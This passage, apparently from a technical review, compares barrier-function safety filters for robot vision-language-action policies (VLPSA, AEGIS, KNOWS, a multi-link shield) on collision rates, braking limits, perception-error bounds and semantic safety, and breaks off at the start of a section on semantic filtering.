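Computing a new barrier on a 0.5 cm grid takes two seconds, long enough for a person to walk up to the robot. On a 3 cm grid it takes 6.5 ms, but cells that size can close a gap that the gripper would fit through. VLPSA therefore solves the equation twice, once on a 3 cm grid for the whole workspace and once on a 1 cm grid for a half-metre cube around the task.

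At each point the filter uses whichever value of h is larger. This is safe because the coarse grid marks a 3 cm cell as occupied if any part of it is. The fine grid can therefore reopen space that the coarse grid had closed, but the coarse grid never opens space that is blocked. The fine grid's h falls to zero at its edge even in empty air, so the filter uses the coarse value there. To avoid a jump when the filter switches grids, the program includes a constraint for each grid and loosens the one with the smaller h by the difference between the two values. This doubles the number of constraints to 1,358 for the 679 points in the timing test, but the program still took only 1.35 ms.

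The time needed to solve the quadratic program therefore seldom limits how much of the robot a filter can protect. KNOWS guards only the hand, with one constraint per obstacle, yet takes 11 ms to solve its program, several times longer than VLPSA takes with over a thousand constraints. For programs of this size, the solver and the hardware affect solve time more than the number of constraints does. Park and colleagues report that the whole KNOWS filter takes 49 ms of its 50 ms cycle, and most of that time goes to perception. The multi-link shield solves its five-constraint program on a laptop processor in 2.2 ms or less in 99% of cycles. On the same laptop, Agarwal and Raghunathan measured 177 ms for each call to π0.5, after reducing it from 343 ms.

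### What wider coverage achieved

On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA raised the collision avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2%, compared with 73.0% for AEGIS under the same rules. VLPSA's collision rate was therefore about a third of AEGIS's (8.8% versus 27.0%). Their safe-success rates were similar, at 52.1% for VLPSA and 54.4% for AEGIS.

| Suite | Avoidance, AEGIS | Avoidance, VLPSA | Safe success, AEGIS | Safe success, VLPSA |
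|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 70.5% | 89.8% | 59.8% | 66.5% |
| Goal | 88.2% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 53.2% |
| Object | 73.5% | 94.2% | 55.0% | 38.2% |
| Long | 59.8% | 94.0% | 26.0% | 50.2% |
| Overall | 73.0% | 91.2% | 54.4% | 52.1% |

Safe success rates were nearly tied overall, but the gaps within some suites were large. VLPSA almost doubled the rate in the Long suite but did much worse in Goal and Object, where it often kept the robot from finishing its task. It also didn't avoid more collisions in Goal.

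Most of VLPSA's advantage on this benchmark seems to come from protecting the held object. When Wilkinson and colleagues removed only the points on that object, overall avoidance fell from 91.2% to 76.7% and safe success from 52.1% to 38.0%. In the Long suite, where the robot has two objects to carry, safe success dropped to 27.8%, close to the AEGIS result. With hundreds of points on the arm but none on the held object, the filter was only slightly better than AEGIS at avoiding collisions, and their margins of error overlap. The comparison is rough because the two filters also represent obstacles differently.

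Wilkinson and colleagues observe that SafeLIBERO's scenes mostly endanger the robot's hand, so the benchmark barely tests protection for the rest of the arm. That protection may matter more in other settings. A robot reaching into a cupboard, with shelves around its forearm, would be a better test.

Using many constraints also doesn't help if they leave a critical part of the robot uncovered. Agarwal and Raghunathan ran OSCBF on SafeLIBERO, and the robot collided in 66.9% of episodes, compared with 83.4% for the unfiltered policy and 30.8% with AEGIS. They used OSCBF's published sphere model of the arm, whose spheres stop short of the open fingertips, while the hand ellipsoid in AEGIS encloses the gripper with a margin. They caution that the result is therefore weak evidence about OSCBF's control method.

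VLPSA's guarantee would imply no collisions if its assumptions held. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% partly to obstacles the sensors never saw and objects that slipped in the gripper. They also blame the simulator's oversized contact shapes. Touching one pushes the arm off its commanded speed, which may cause a real collision.

### People in the workspace

Wilkinson and colleagues also tested VLPSA on a real Franka FR3 arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl on a table without obstacles, then added obstacles. The unfiltered policy completed the task but hit several objects, while the filtered one completed it without a collision.

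In a longer trial, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace and got in the robot's way. The robot put the banana in the bowl twice and resumed its task each time the way was clear. Three loops ran at different rates. The VLA produced a new chunk of 16 actions 10 times a second, the system updated the map and solved Poisson's equation 40 times a second, and the quadratic program used the latest Poisson solution to correct the joint speeds 150 times a second.

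Wilkinson and colleagues describe this as the first hardware demonstration of whole-arm protection for a VLA among moving obstacles. It shows that the computation is fast enough, but it doesn't establish a failure rate, because they describe individual trials and don't report how many succeeded or ended in a collision. They plot h for each link, and it stays positive throughout, but h comes from the robot's own map, so the plot has the same weakness as the one for AEGIS.

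### Braking distance

VLPSA commands joint speeds, and its theory assumes that the arm adopts a new speed immediately. A real arm has mass, so it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop from speed v with maximum deceleration a. If a is 2 m/s², the arm needs 25 cm to stop from 1 m/s and 1 m to stop from 2 m/s.

A faster computer shortens only the delay before braking starts. At 1 m/s, the hand moves up to 2.5 cm before the next 40 Hz map update and up to 0.7 cm before the next 150 Hz correction. An infinitely fast computer would eliminate those roughly 3 cm, but the arm would still need 25 cm to brake. Moving slowly helps far more, since the same arm stops within 1 cm at 0.2 m/s. This is one reason filters that don't account for braking can work for slow tabletop tasks.

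The usual barrier condition v ≤ γh, where h is the distance D to the edge of the forbidden zone, takes up even more room. A hand moving at this limit has to decelerate at γv, so with a speed of 1 m/s and a maximum deceleration a of 2 m/s², γ can be at most 2 per second. The filter then starts to slow the hand 50 cm from the edge, twice the distance it needs to brake. Using h = D − v²/(2a) instead accounts for the stopping distance, so the hand can keep moving at 1 m/s until it is 25 cm from the edge.

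For an arm that accepts torque commands, Morton and Pavone apply the barrier condition twice. The first application gives a speed limit, which the second treats as a new barrier, h₂ = γh − v, by limiting how fast h₂ may fall. In the example of the hand and the glass, with both gains at 10 per second as in all their experiments, the acceleration towards the glass may be at most 100h − 20v. When the hand is 7 cm from the glass, h is 5 cm because of the 2 cm margin. If the hand is moving towards the glass at 0.5 m/s, the limit is 100 × 0.05 − 20 × 0.5 = −5 m/s², so it has to brake at 5 m/s² or more. If the motors can brake it at only 2 m/s², no command satisfies the condition.

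Morton and Pavone acknowledge that adding the motor limits to the quadratic program doesn't solve this. The program then won't request more braking than the motors can deliver, but the hand may already be too close to stop in time. The barrier has to exclude states from which the motors can't stop the arm in time. For a hand moving in a straight line, a barrier that includes the stopping distance v²/(2a) does this. For seven joints whose motors affect one another, finding exactly those states is the reachability problem again, with 14 variables and 10^28 cells. The CBF-QP needs little computation partly because it leaves this problem to the designer, who supplies h. Engineers usually handle it with low speeds and generous margins.

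Moving obstacles make the limits tighter. Suppose a person's hand approaches the robot at 1.5 m/s and h is 5 cm. With a gain of 10 per second, the robot's speed towards the person may be at most 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 m/s, so it must retreat at 1 m/s or faster. If the person gets closer, the robot must retreat even faster. Wilkinson and colleagues note that a fast enough obstacle requires speeds beyond the robot's limits, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

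### When no command is allowed

The program always has a solution if the robot controls its speed directly, nothing else moves, and h is not negative at any protected point. Standing still then satisfies every constraint, because h doesn't fall anywhere. The constraints can conflict when any of these conditions fails.

Suppose two objects approach a hand from the left and the right at 0.2 m/s each, with h at 1 cm on both sides. At a gain of 10 per second, each gap may shrink at no more than 0.1 m/s. The hand must therefore move right at 0.1 m/s or more to meet the limit for the left gap, and left at least as fast to meet the limit for the right gap, so no velocity satisfies both. An updated map can cause the same problem even when nothing moves, if it places parts of the arm inside two enlarged obstacles.

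Engineers often add slack to the program, which lets it violate a constraint for a large penalty. Morton and Pavone find that this usually produces a reasonable command, but it gives up the safety guarantee. Wilkinson and colleagues criticise slack for that reason in their April paper. They argue that deriving all constraints from a single barrier function h keeps the constraints from conflicting, although their tests with wide spacing show that this doesn't always work.

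Two of the filters for VLAs respond in opposite ways when they find no solution. KNOWS commands zero movement, while the multi-link shield executes the policy's unfiltered action and records the event. The shield therefore stops filtering just when the robot has the least room to move, and the command it lets through comes from the same policy that took the robot there. Agarwal and Raghunathan acknowledge that this fallback is not certified, and they present their lower collision rate as an empirical result, not a guarantee.

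Stopping is the better choice for an arm bolted to a table. Somebody can still walk into the arm, but its own speed no longer adds to the impact. The arm needs some distance to brake, so a filter that starts braking only after its optimisation fails may be too late. The predictive filters that Hsu and colleagues review avoid this problem because the robot can then carry out the fallback plan that the filter checked in an earlier cycle.

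### Robots that cannot simply stop

Stopping suddenly may make a humanoid fall. A standard simplified model of walking treats the robot as a weight at a constant height above its foot. In this model, if the weight is 0.9 m up and moving forward at 0.6 m/s directly above the ankle, the robot can come to rest without another step only if it can support itself about 18 cm ahead of the ankle. If its foot reaches only 15 cm ahead, a robot that freezes its joints at that moment falls over, possibly onto the person it was supposed to avoid.

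The filter can therefore no longer handle hazards separately. Pulling an arm back from a person shifts the robot's weight, so the filter has to choose the arm's movement together with the forces at the feet. The state space is also far larger. A robot with 33 joints has at least 66 state variables, so a reachability grid with 100 points per variable would have at least 10^132 cells.

*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies a barrier-function filter to TOCABI, a humanoid with 33 joints. "Input-to-state safe" means that a limited disturbance, such as a push or a modelling error, can take the robot only a limited distance outside the safe set. The experiments on the real robot involve balancing on one leg, keeping the hands within set limits, and avoiding obstacles while a person controls the robot remotely. The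 controller runs at 2,000 Hz, so each cycle lasts half a millisecond. VLPSA's quadratic program alone takes almost three times as long, and a version for a humanoid would need more points and more unknowns.

Poisson safety functions have also been used on humanoids. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bena, Bahati and colleagues that combines them with predictive control. Planning ahead suits a walking robot because where it can stop depends on steps it hasn't taken yet. But a person steered the robot in the TOCABI obstacle test, and VLPSA, AEGIS, KNOWS and the multi-link shield have all been tested on arms with a fixed base. None of these experiments address the harder problem of whole-body filtering for a VLA that also has to keep a humanoid upright.

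## How much protection does perception error cost?

A barrier-function filter acts on an estimate of where things are, so it can fail when that estimate is wrong, even if it computes everything else correctly. The earlier example of the hand and the glass had a 2 cm margin and a gain of 10 per second. If the cameras place the glass 3 cm too far away, the estimated distance is still 3 cm when the hand touches the glass. The estimated h is then 1 cm, so the filter, whose condition has held throughout, still lets the hand move towards the glass at up to 0.1 m/s.

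### Ways to be wrong about a glass

An error in position is dangerous only when it places the object farther from the hand than it really is. If the cameras place the glass 3 cm too near, the hand stops early. An error in shape can create danger on every side, because an ellipsoid that is too small leaves part of the object outside it all the way round. Shape is also hard to measure, since a camera sees only the near side of an object.

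Estimates also go out of date. If somebody slides the glass along the table at 5 cm/s, an estimate that is one second old is 5 cm off. If the filter locates the glass only once, at the start, the error grows as long as the glass moves away.

A wider margin helps with errors in position, shape and timing if the designer knows how large they can get, but it doesn't protect an object that has no constraint in the filter. If the vision-language model identifies the milk carton as the obstacle when the glass is in the way, the filter may locate the carton to the millimetre and still leave the glass unprotected. If no sensor detects the glass, the program contains no constraint for it.

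### How much to tighten the constraint

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, worked out how much stricter the barrier condition must be when the error has a known limit. Suppose perception outputs an estimate x̂ of the true state x, and the two differ by at most ε. Safety requires the barrier condition at the true state:

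∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The filter can calculate the left side only at x̂. To find out how wrong the result can be, the designer needs three constants. L_f is the most that the first term can change per unit of change in the state, and L_α is the same for the third term. The middle term also depends on the action, so it can change by at most L_g‖u‖ per unit. Going from the estimate to the true state therefore lowers the left side by no more than ε(L_f + L_α + L_g‖u‖), and the filter is safe if it demands that much extra:

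∇h(x̂)·f(x̂) + ∇h(x̂)·g(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(L_f + L_α + L_g‖u‖)

h is a measurement-robust control barrier function if, for every estimate that can arise in the safe set, some action satisfies a strict version of this inequality. With ε = 0, the inequality is the ordinary barrier condition. The constraint now includes the size of the action, ‖u‖, so the filter has to solve a second-order cone program instead of a quadratic program. The problem is still convex, and fast solvers exist for it.

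For the hand and the glass, L_f is zero because nothing moves without a command. L_g is also zero because a given speed shrinks the distance at the same rate everywhere. Only L_α remains, and it equals the gain of 10 per second. The speed limit becomes v ≤ 10(h − ε), where h is the estimated value. A 3 cm error bound therefore works like 3 cm of extra margin, and the hand now stops at an estimated distance of 5 cm. If the cameras overestimate by the full 3 cm, the hand is actually 2 cm from the glass, as intended.

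### When the bound leaves no room to act

If the cameras are accurate, the same hand stops 5 cm from the glass, and if they underestimate the distance by 3 cm, it stops 8 cm away. A robot that has to bring its hand within 4 cm of the glass to pick up a spoon can do so only when the cameras overestimate the distance by at least 1 cm.

In three dimensions, the term with ‖u‖ also matters, because an error in position makes the direction of the glass uncertain. If the hand is treated as a point and the glass as an upright cylinder with a radius of 4 cm, the 2 cm margin means the hand should stay at least 6 cm from the cylinder's axis. At that distance, a 1 cm shift can turn the direction "away from the glass" by about a sixth of a radian, so L_g is 1/6 per centimetre. With an error bound of 3 cm, the robust condition subtracts half the hand's speed from the rate at which it moves away from the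 glass, so a retreat at 0.2 m/s counts as only 0.1 m/s.

If the bound is 6 cm, the condition subtracts the whole speed, and no movement counts as a retreat any more. The condition then has a solution only where the estimated h is at least 6 cm. Any closer, no command satisfies it, not even moving straight back. Dean and colleagues give the general limit. The program is sure to have a solution only if

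ε < max{ ‖∇h·g‖ / L_g , (∇h·f + α(h)) / (L_f + L_α) }

with everything evaluated at the estimate. In the example, this means that ε must be below 6 cm or below the estimated h, whichever is larger. A designer who wants to check the condition in advance has to do so for true states instead of estimates, and both limits are then half as large.

Tests of a robust barrier filter used a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to balance. A model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the robot's position and tilt from a virtual camera. An ordinary barrier filter let the robot leave the safe set. The robust filter, which assumed errors of up to 0.2, kept it inside, even though the largest error in that run was 0.201. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) later applied the method to a physical Segway with a stereo camera.

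Researchers have since looked for less demanding conditions. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) proposes a robust barrier that keeps the robot in the original safe set if errors are small. If errors are larger, the barrier keeps the robot only in an inflated set, which includes some states the designer meant to exclude.

Other filters search for a single action that is safe for every position the obstacle might have. This is difficult when the obstacle lies straight ahead. If it may be slightly to the left or right of the path, neither swerve is safe in both cases, and the robot hesitates in front of it. Rober, Jia and How (2026) compared several of these methods in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, using a simulated quadrotor that had to fly around an obstacle with a radius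 of 25 cm. At an error setting of 0.3, the higher of the two in their quadrotor table, an ordinary barrier filter collided in 17.7% of 1,000 flights, and a robust filter that adapts its margin to the error collided in 15.7%. The filter that covers every possible position had no collisions, but 2% of its flights ran out of time, and it needed 45 ms per step, compared with 0.47 ms for the ordinary filter.

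The paper's own method is a compromise that assumes the worst case for the parts of the condition that don't depend on the action, but calculates the action's effect only at the estimated state. It had no collisions and took 2.27 ms per step. Because it ignores part of the uncertainty, it needs a separate check after each solution that the chosen action is safe. A neural network trained to imitate this filter and be less cautious cut the time to 0.57 ms but gave up the formal guarantee.

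Rober and colleagues tested the network version on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that tracked its own position from its joints and motion sensors. Its estimate of the distance walked was up to 18% too low, and they shifted its position estimate sideways by another 15 cm. The robot hit an obstacle in 3 of 10 runs with an ordinary barrier filter and in none with the learned robust filter. But they had set the robust filter's error bound to cover both the drift and the shift, which they could do because they had measured the drift beforehand and added the shift themselves.

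### Getting the bound from data

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, could supply such a bound without a theory of how the cameras fail. The designer collects calibration scenes in which the true position of each obstacle is known, runs the perception system on them, and records the size of each error. With 99 scenes and a target of 95%, the designer sorts the errors and takes the 95th smallest. If that is 4 cm, the error in a new scene will be at most 4 cm with at least 95% probability. A target of 99.9% requires at least 999 scenes, and with exactly 999 the bound is the largest error.

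*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses this method to decide how much to inflate the ellipsoids around detected obstacles. The result holds for any perception system and any distribution of errors, but it requires the scenes to be exchangeable, as *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes in combining the method with a barrier function. This means that the new scene must be like one more random draw from the source of the calibration scenes, so that its error is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors.

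This assumption fails in a new kitchen. If the designer calibrated on ceramic mugs under laboratory lights and the robot then encounters wine glasses in front of a sunny window, the 4 cm error bound is not guaranteed to hold. The problem is worse for robot foundation models, because they are meant to work in places where nobody has collected data.

Even without a change of scene, the 95% is an average over scenes, and the remaining 5% could include every scene with a transparent object. The 95% also applies only to a single estimate. If a robot made 100 independent estimates during a task, the chance that all of them stayed within the bound could be as low as 0.6%. Successive camera images resemble each other, so the real chance is probably higher, but the method gives no estimate of how much higher.

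Adaptive conformal inference relaxes the assumption by updating the bound during use, widening it after a miss and narrowing it after a run of successes. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies it to a learned filter to decide when the robot should abandon its task and switch to the safest policy available. The adaptation controls how often the bound fails in the long run, but the first failure could still break a glass. It also requires the robot to learn the correct answer after each prediction.

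Dean and colleagues derive a related limit from the training data. In their simplified model, the error at a given state is at most Lr + σ/√N, where N is the number of training examples within a distance r of that state, and L and σ are constants. Quadrupling N halves the second term, and the bound is infinite when N is zero.

### Following a moving obstacle

The multi-link shield of Agarwal and Raghunathan has no error bound of this kind, but it is designed to keep the error small. Its experiments are useful here because they replace parts of the perception system with perfect information and count the collisions that remain.

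The shield identifies the obstacle and fits an ellipsoid to it at the start, much as AEGIS does. It then protects five ellipsoids on the robot, three along the forearm and two on the wrist and gripper. The elbow and upper arm have none. Each of the robot's ellipsoids adds a constraint to the same quadratic program.

The shield follows the obstacle using optical flow, which measures how small patches of an image have moved since an earlier image. It selects a grid of pixels on the obstacle, discards those whose depth doesn't match, and tracks the rest in images from a fixed external camera. It takes the median movement of these pixels as the obstacle's movement in the image. To convert this into a position in the room, the shield assumes that the obstacle stays at the same height. It then moves the ellipsoid to that position but never changes its shape or orientation, so a bottle that tips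 over would keep an upright ellipsoid. An update takes about 3 ms on a laptop processor and happens every fifth control step, or four times a second. KNOWS also updates the positions of obstacles as they move, but it runs a neural network at every step to do so.

Agarwal and Raghunathan tested the shield on scenes from SafeLIBERO with six kinds of obstacle motion. The obstacle stood still, circled with a radius of 2.5 cm, moved back and forth over 30 cm, or moved 5, 15 or 30 cm in one direction and stopped. When it moved, its speed was 5 cm/s. They ran each method for 624 episodes with each kind of motion.

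| Obstacle motion | Collision rate, π0.5 alone | Collision rate, AEGIS | Collision rate, multi-link shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 83.49% | 22.76% | 21.15% |
| 5 cm one way | 72.76% | 42.47% | 25.32% |
| 15 cm one way | 53.04% | 40.22% | 24.52% |
| 30 cm one way | 45.99% | 29.17% | 22.44% |
| 30 cm back and forth | 59.62% | 41.67% | 36.54% |
| Circle | 78.85% | 38.14% | 33.65% |
| Average | 65.62% | 35.74% | 27.27% |

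AEGIS and the shield collided about equally often with a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle moved just 5 cm, AEGIS's collision rate nearly doubled, while the shield's rose by about four percentage points. An outdated estimate of the obstacle's position would produce this difference, but the filters also guard different parts of the arm, which might contribute. The shield did worst when the obstacle kept coming back.

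On average, the safe-success rate rose from 29.35% without a filter to 50.43% with the shield. AEGIS reached 44.90%, which was not statistically significantly different from the shield's rate. If only episodes with recorded contact between robot and obstacle count as collisions, the average collision rate fell from 53.85% without a filter to 13.17% with the shield. In trials on the physical SO-101 arm, which also used a moving obstacle (carried by hand), the shield cut the number of episodes with contact from 11 of 16 to 3.

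The obstacle is slow, moving at 5 cm/s, so it travels 1.25 cm between two updates. A person's hand at 1.5 m/s would move 37 cm in the same time. The shield's barrier condition has no term for the obstacle's velocity.

### Replacing perception with the truth

For the obstacle that moves 30 cm in one direction, Agarwal and Raghunathan gave the filter increasingly accurate information.

| Information available to the filter | Collision rate | Safe-success rate |
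|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45.99% | 42.15% |
| Estimate frozen at the start | 30.29% | 45.51% |
| Full system: fitted shape, optical flow | 22.44% | 56.41% |
| Fitted shape, true motion | 20.19% | 60.90% |
| Exact shape, true motion | 18.43% | 60.10% |

Perfect information lowered the collision rate by 27.6 points, which is the most that this filter could achieve here. The full system achieved 23.5 of those points. The missing 4 points correspond to 25 of the 624 episodes, of which errors in the fitted shape and position account for 11 and errors in tracking for 14. A frozen estimate gave up almost 12 points, so the outdated estimate was by far the most expensive of these errors. (The frozen version also used a different text prompt to find the obstacle, so part of that gap may have another cause.)

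The filter with perfect information still had collisions in 115 episodes, compared with 140 for the full system. Better cameras could therefore have prevented fewer than a fifth of the remaining collisions. Agarwal and Raghunathan don't break down the others by cause, but their design allows collisions in several ways. The filter doesn't protect the elbow, the upper arm or any held object. It predicts how the forearm will move from the command for the hand, and the simulated arm may move its joints differently. When the optimization program has no solution, the system sends the unfiltered command.

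Hu and colleagues attribute AEGIS's collisions mainly to faulty perception. Agarwal and Raghunathan also tested a version of their filter that, like AEGIS, guards only the hand. With stationary obstacles, it collided in 31.31% of episodes using cameras and in 21.94% with exact geometry. By this measure, perception explains about 30% of the collisions of a hand-only filter. With all five ellipsoids, the rate was 25.19% with cameras and 14.44% with exact geometry, so perception explains about 43%. Its share grows as the filter covers more of the arm because fewer collisions with other causes remain. Perception matters, as Hu and colleagues say, but it was probably not the main cause of collisions for a filter that guards only the hand.

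A smaller experiment points in the same direction but is harder to interpret. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) kept the barrier constraint of an AEGIS-style filter and added a preference for a route around the obstacle. Avoidance on SafeLIBERO rose from 64.7% to 69.1%, a gain of 14 episodes out of 320. It rose from 56.3% to 76.3% in the Object suite but fell slightly in two of the other three. If changing the route prevents a collision, perception error can't be its only cause. But a wider route also leaves more room for a badly placed ellipsoid, so this result doesn't separate perception error from poor routing.

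### Small errors, rare errors and too many updates

In the hand-and-glass example, an error of 3 cm is enough to cause a collision. Real filters tolerate error better. The shield's median error in estimating the centre of a stationary obstacle was 2.1 cm. When Agarwal and Raghunathan shifted the ellipsoid by 2.5 cm, the filter kept 92% of its benefit, and at 5 cm it kept 73%. Many shifts do no harm because they move the ellipsoid towards the hand or sideways, and an ellipsoid around a box-shaped object includes some empty space. Moving the real obstacle away from a frozen ellipsoid reduced the benefit more, to 82% at 2.5 cm and 28% at 5 cm.

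The collision rate changed little, staying between 22.8% and 24.8%, whether the shield tracked the obstacle at every control step or only once a second. It rose to 28.4% with updates every two seconds. The average position error was at least 4.8 cm at all of these rates, and it was 3.7 cm even when the tracker was given the true motion. Most of the error therefore came from the first fit, which tracking can't correct.

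Detecting a stationary obstacle again and fitting a new ellipsoid raised the collision rate by 8.8 points, because each new fit had a slightly different shape and made the barrier jump. When the obstacle moved 30 cm, refitting made almost no difference (30.13%, compared with 30.29% for the frozen estimate). To avoid confusing one object with another, the system accepted a new fit only if it was within 5 cm of the previous one. It therefore rejected correct fits once the obstacle had moved farther, and in 440 of the 624 episodes it accepted no new fits.

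Misidentification hardly affected the averages. The collision rate was 22.44% both with the correct names and with names from a vision-language model. However, in six episodes the model produced the same plausible but wrong phrase, so the filter protected a different object. All six involved the object that the detector was worst at matching to a phrase, so a robot that encountered this object every day would fail repeatedly in the same way.

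### Real depth, hidden objects and learned scenes

All the collision rates above come from tests with simulated cameras, which return the exact distance to every visible surface. Real depth cameras misjudge distances and produce "flying pixels", stray points between an object's edge and the background. Perception error therefore probably reduced protection less in the staged test, where the loss was 4 points, than it would on a real robot. The 16 shielded episodes on the SO-101 arm used a real depth camera, but they are too few to show how much worse perception was, and nobody repeated them with exact positions.

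Some filters build the barrier directly from measured points, without first identifying objects. VLPSA computes its barrier from an occupancy map, so it can avoid a glass without recognizing it, and a wrong label can't make it ignore an obstacle. But any stray point can become an obstacle. Wilkinson and colleagues found that false points are most harmful next to the robot's own arm, where they can leave the program without a solution or make the robot try to avoid itself. VLPSA therefore discards measurements close to the arm, adding a 2 cm margin for noise, calibration drift and arm movement during a laser scan. This is safe only if no real obstacle is already that close when the robot starts.

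Filtering doesn't help with surfaces that the sensors can't see. A glass behind a cereal box doesn't appear in the point cloud, and a robot that reaches into a cupboard blocks its own view with its arm. The designer has to choose whether the map treats hidden space as free, in which case the hand may hit the glass, or as occupied, in which case the robot can't reach behind the box even when nothing is there. More cameras reduce the hidden space but don't eliminate it, and Wilkinson and colleagues, who used four sensors, still list occlusion as a limitation. A tracker has the same problem when the arm passes in front of a moving obstacle. The multi-link shield then leaves the ellipsoid at its last accepted position and searches the image nearby. If the obstacle moves at 5 cm/s, the error can grow by 5 cm for each second it is hidden.

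Space can also be described with a learned 3D model such as a neural radiance field, a network trained on photographs of a place that can render views from positions where nobody took a picture. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) cites 2023 work by Tong, Dawson and Fan that combined such models with barrier functions. Rendering lets a filter predict what the camera would see after a proposed action and evaluate the barrier there. However, the model is based on the room as it was photographed, so it becomes outdated when a chair moves. If no photograph shows the back of an object, the network's rendering of it is a guess.

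Wilkinson and colleagues suggest predicting the hidden parts of objects so that their filter can work with fewer sensors. A good prediction would let the robot reach behind the cereal box more often. But the guarantee holds only if the estimated obstacles are at least as large as the real ones, and a network that has learned the usual shape of a mug may leave out the handle on the far side.

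## Who tells the filter what counts as unsafe?

A barrier-function filter enforces only the function h that it is given. Suppose a robot carries a full cup of water 30 cm above an open laptop. Every distance constraint is satisfied, so the filter leaves the next command unchanged even if that command tips the cup. The filter has measured the scene correctly but has no constraint against carrying water over electronics, so better cameras and faster solvers wouldn't help.

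A home needs many constraints of this kind. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples: a soft toy must not go on a hot stove, a guest with a nut allergy must not get peanuts, a wine glass has to stay upright, and a knife should not point at a person. The paper calls this semantic safety, since the danger depends on what things are as well as where they are. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on an earlier generation of Google DeepMind's robot models, calls such constraints "innumerable". A general-purpose robot therefore has to get many of its constraints after it arrives. Researchers have tried taking them from the policy, a language model, rules generated in bulk, and the person in the room.

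### Something has to be exempt

Even plain collision avoidance requires a judgement, because the filter has to exempt whatever the robot should pick up. The exemption also has to change during the task. When a robot puts a soup can and a box of cream cheese in a basket, it should avoid the cream cheese while it fetches the can, and then grasp it. Whether an object is hazardous also depends on its surroundings, since a knife that is useful at a chopping board is dangerous next to a child's hand.

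AEGIS uses a vision-language model to identify one obstacle at the start and leaves everything else unprotected. KNOWS treats every object as an obstacle except the one the policy is currently reaching for. Park and colleagues identify that object from information inside the VLA. A VLA like π0.5 is a transformer, which divides the camera image into patches and processes them in many layers, each with several attention heads. When the network generates an action, each head gives every patch a weight that determines how much the patch contributes to the head's output.

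Park and colleagues ran π0.5 for four episodes, one for each task in SafeLIBERO's Spatial suite at Level I. They scored each attention head by how much of its weight fell on the current target, first the object to grasp and then the place to put it. Only a few heads scored well. They chose the best one, head 3 in layer 12, and used it for all four suites without retraining.

At each control step, KNOWS projects every object's ellipsoid onto the camera image and calculates a score for each object i:

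d_i = (attention weight on object i) / (visible area of object i)

Both quantities are sums over the last several images, because a single image is too noisy. Without the division, a cereal box could outscore a small cup just by covering more patches. KNOWS picks the highest-scoring object as the target only if it leads the next one by a set margin. Otherwise, it exempts nothing. Reading the attention head takes 0.8 ms, since the VLA has already done most of the computation.

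Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with their imitation of AEGIS, which receives the obstacle's exact outline at the start and never updates it. In the moving scenes, the obstacle slides for 1.5 seconds and then stops. The table averages their results over the four suites.

| Filter | Collision rate, static | Safe-success rate, static | Collision rate, moving | Safe-success rate, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
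| π0.5 alone | 82.3% | 15.8% | 76.3% | 21.4% |
| Obstacle located once | 20.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% | 25.5% |
| KNOWS | 27.4% | 56.8% | 26.9% | 55.8% |

With moving obstacles, KNOWS had a collision rate 44 percentage points lower than the other filter's. It differs from that filter in reading the target from the policy and in locating every object again at each step. The second difference probably explains most of the reduction, and a filter that tracked one correctly named obstacle might do about as well.

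The static scenes are a better test of target identification, although the comparison filter still had the advantage of exact outlines. KNOWS roughly matched it on safe success but collided somewhat more often. About three-quarters of the extra collisions came from the Long suite, where KNOWS collided in 42.5% of episodes and the comparison filter in 23.0%. The exemption also has to change most often in that suite, because the robot handles one object after another.

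### Is KNOWS still an independent check?

A filter is most useful when the policy is wrong. KNOWS gets the positions of objects from depth cameras and corrects the command with a quadratic program, and neither step relies on the VLA being right. But KNOWS also exempts the target object from the filter, and it uses the VLA's attention head to identify the target. If a user asks for the bowl and the VLA reaches for the wine glass by mistake, the attention head will probably put its weight on the wine glass. KNOWS then removes the glass from the list of obstacles, and the filter won't stop the hand from knocking it over. A harmful instruction has the same effect. If somebody tells the robot to push a vase off a shelf, the vase is the target, so KNOWS exempts it from the filter.

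An experiment in the same paper shows that attention and failure are related. Park and colleagues recorded the chosen head's weights in 80 Long episodes while their comparison filter protected the robot. The robot completed the task in 44 and failed in 36. Early in an episode, the correct object's score was usually higher if the robot went on to succeed. In a random pair of one successful and one failed episode, the successful one has the higher score 89% of the time.

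Park and colleagues see this as a possible early warning of failure. But it also means the filter has the worst information about the target in the episodes where the policy is about to fail. If the attention spreads over several objects instead, none leads by the required margin, so KNOWS protects everything and the robot can't grasp anything. If the attention settles on the wrong object, that object loses its protection. The experiment doesn't separate these two cases.

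KNOWS therefore computes its geometry independently of the policy but relies on the policy to choose what to protect. A second model could identify the target from the instruction, and the filter could exempt an object only when that model and the policy agree. This would catch the mistaken wine glass but not the vase. The filter also depends on a segmentation network that Park and colleagues fine-tuned to find movable objects. If the network misses an object, the filter does not treat it as an obstacle. They describe their barrier as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate.

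### From a sentence to a forbidden region

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a filter for cases like the cup and the laptop. They designed it before AEGIS and tested it with human operators and small learned policies, not with a VLA.

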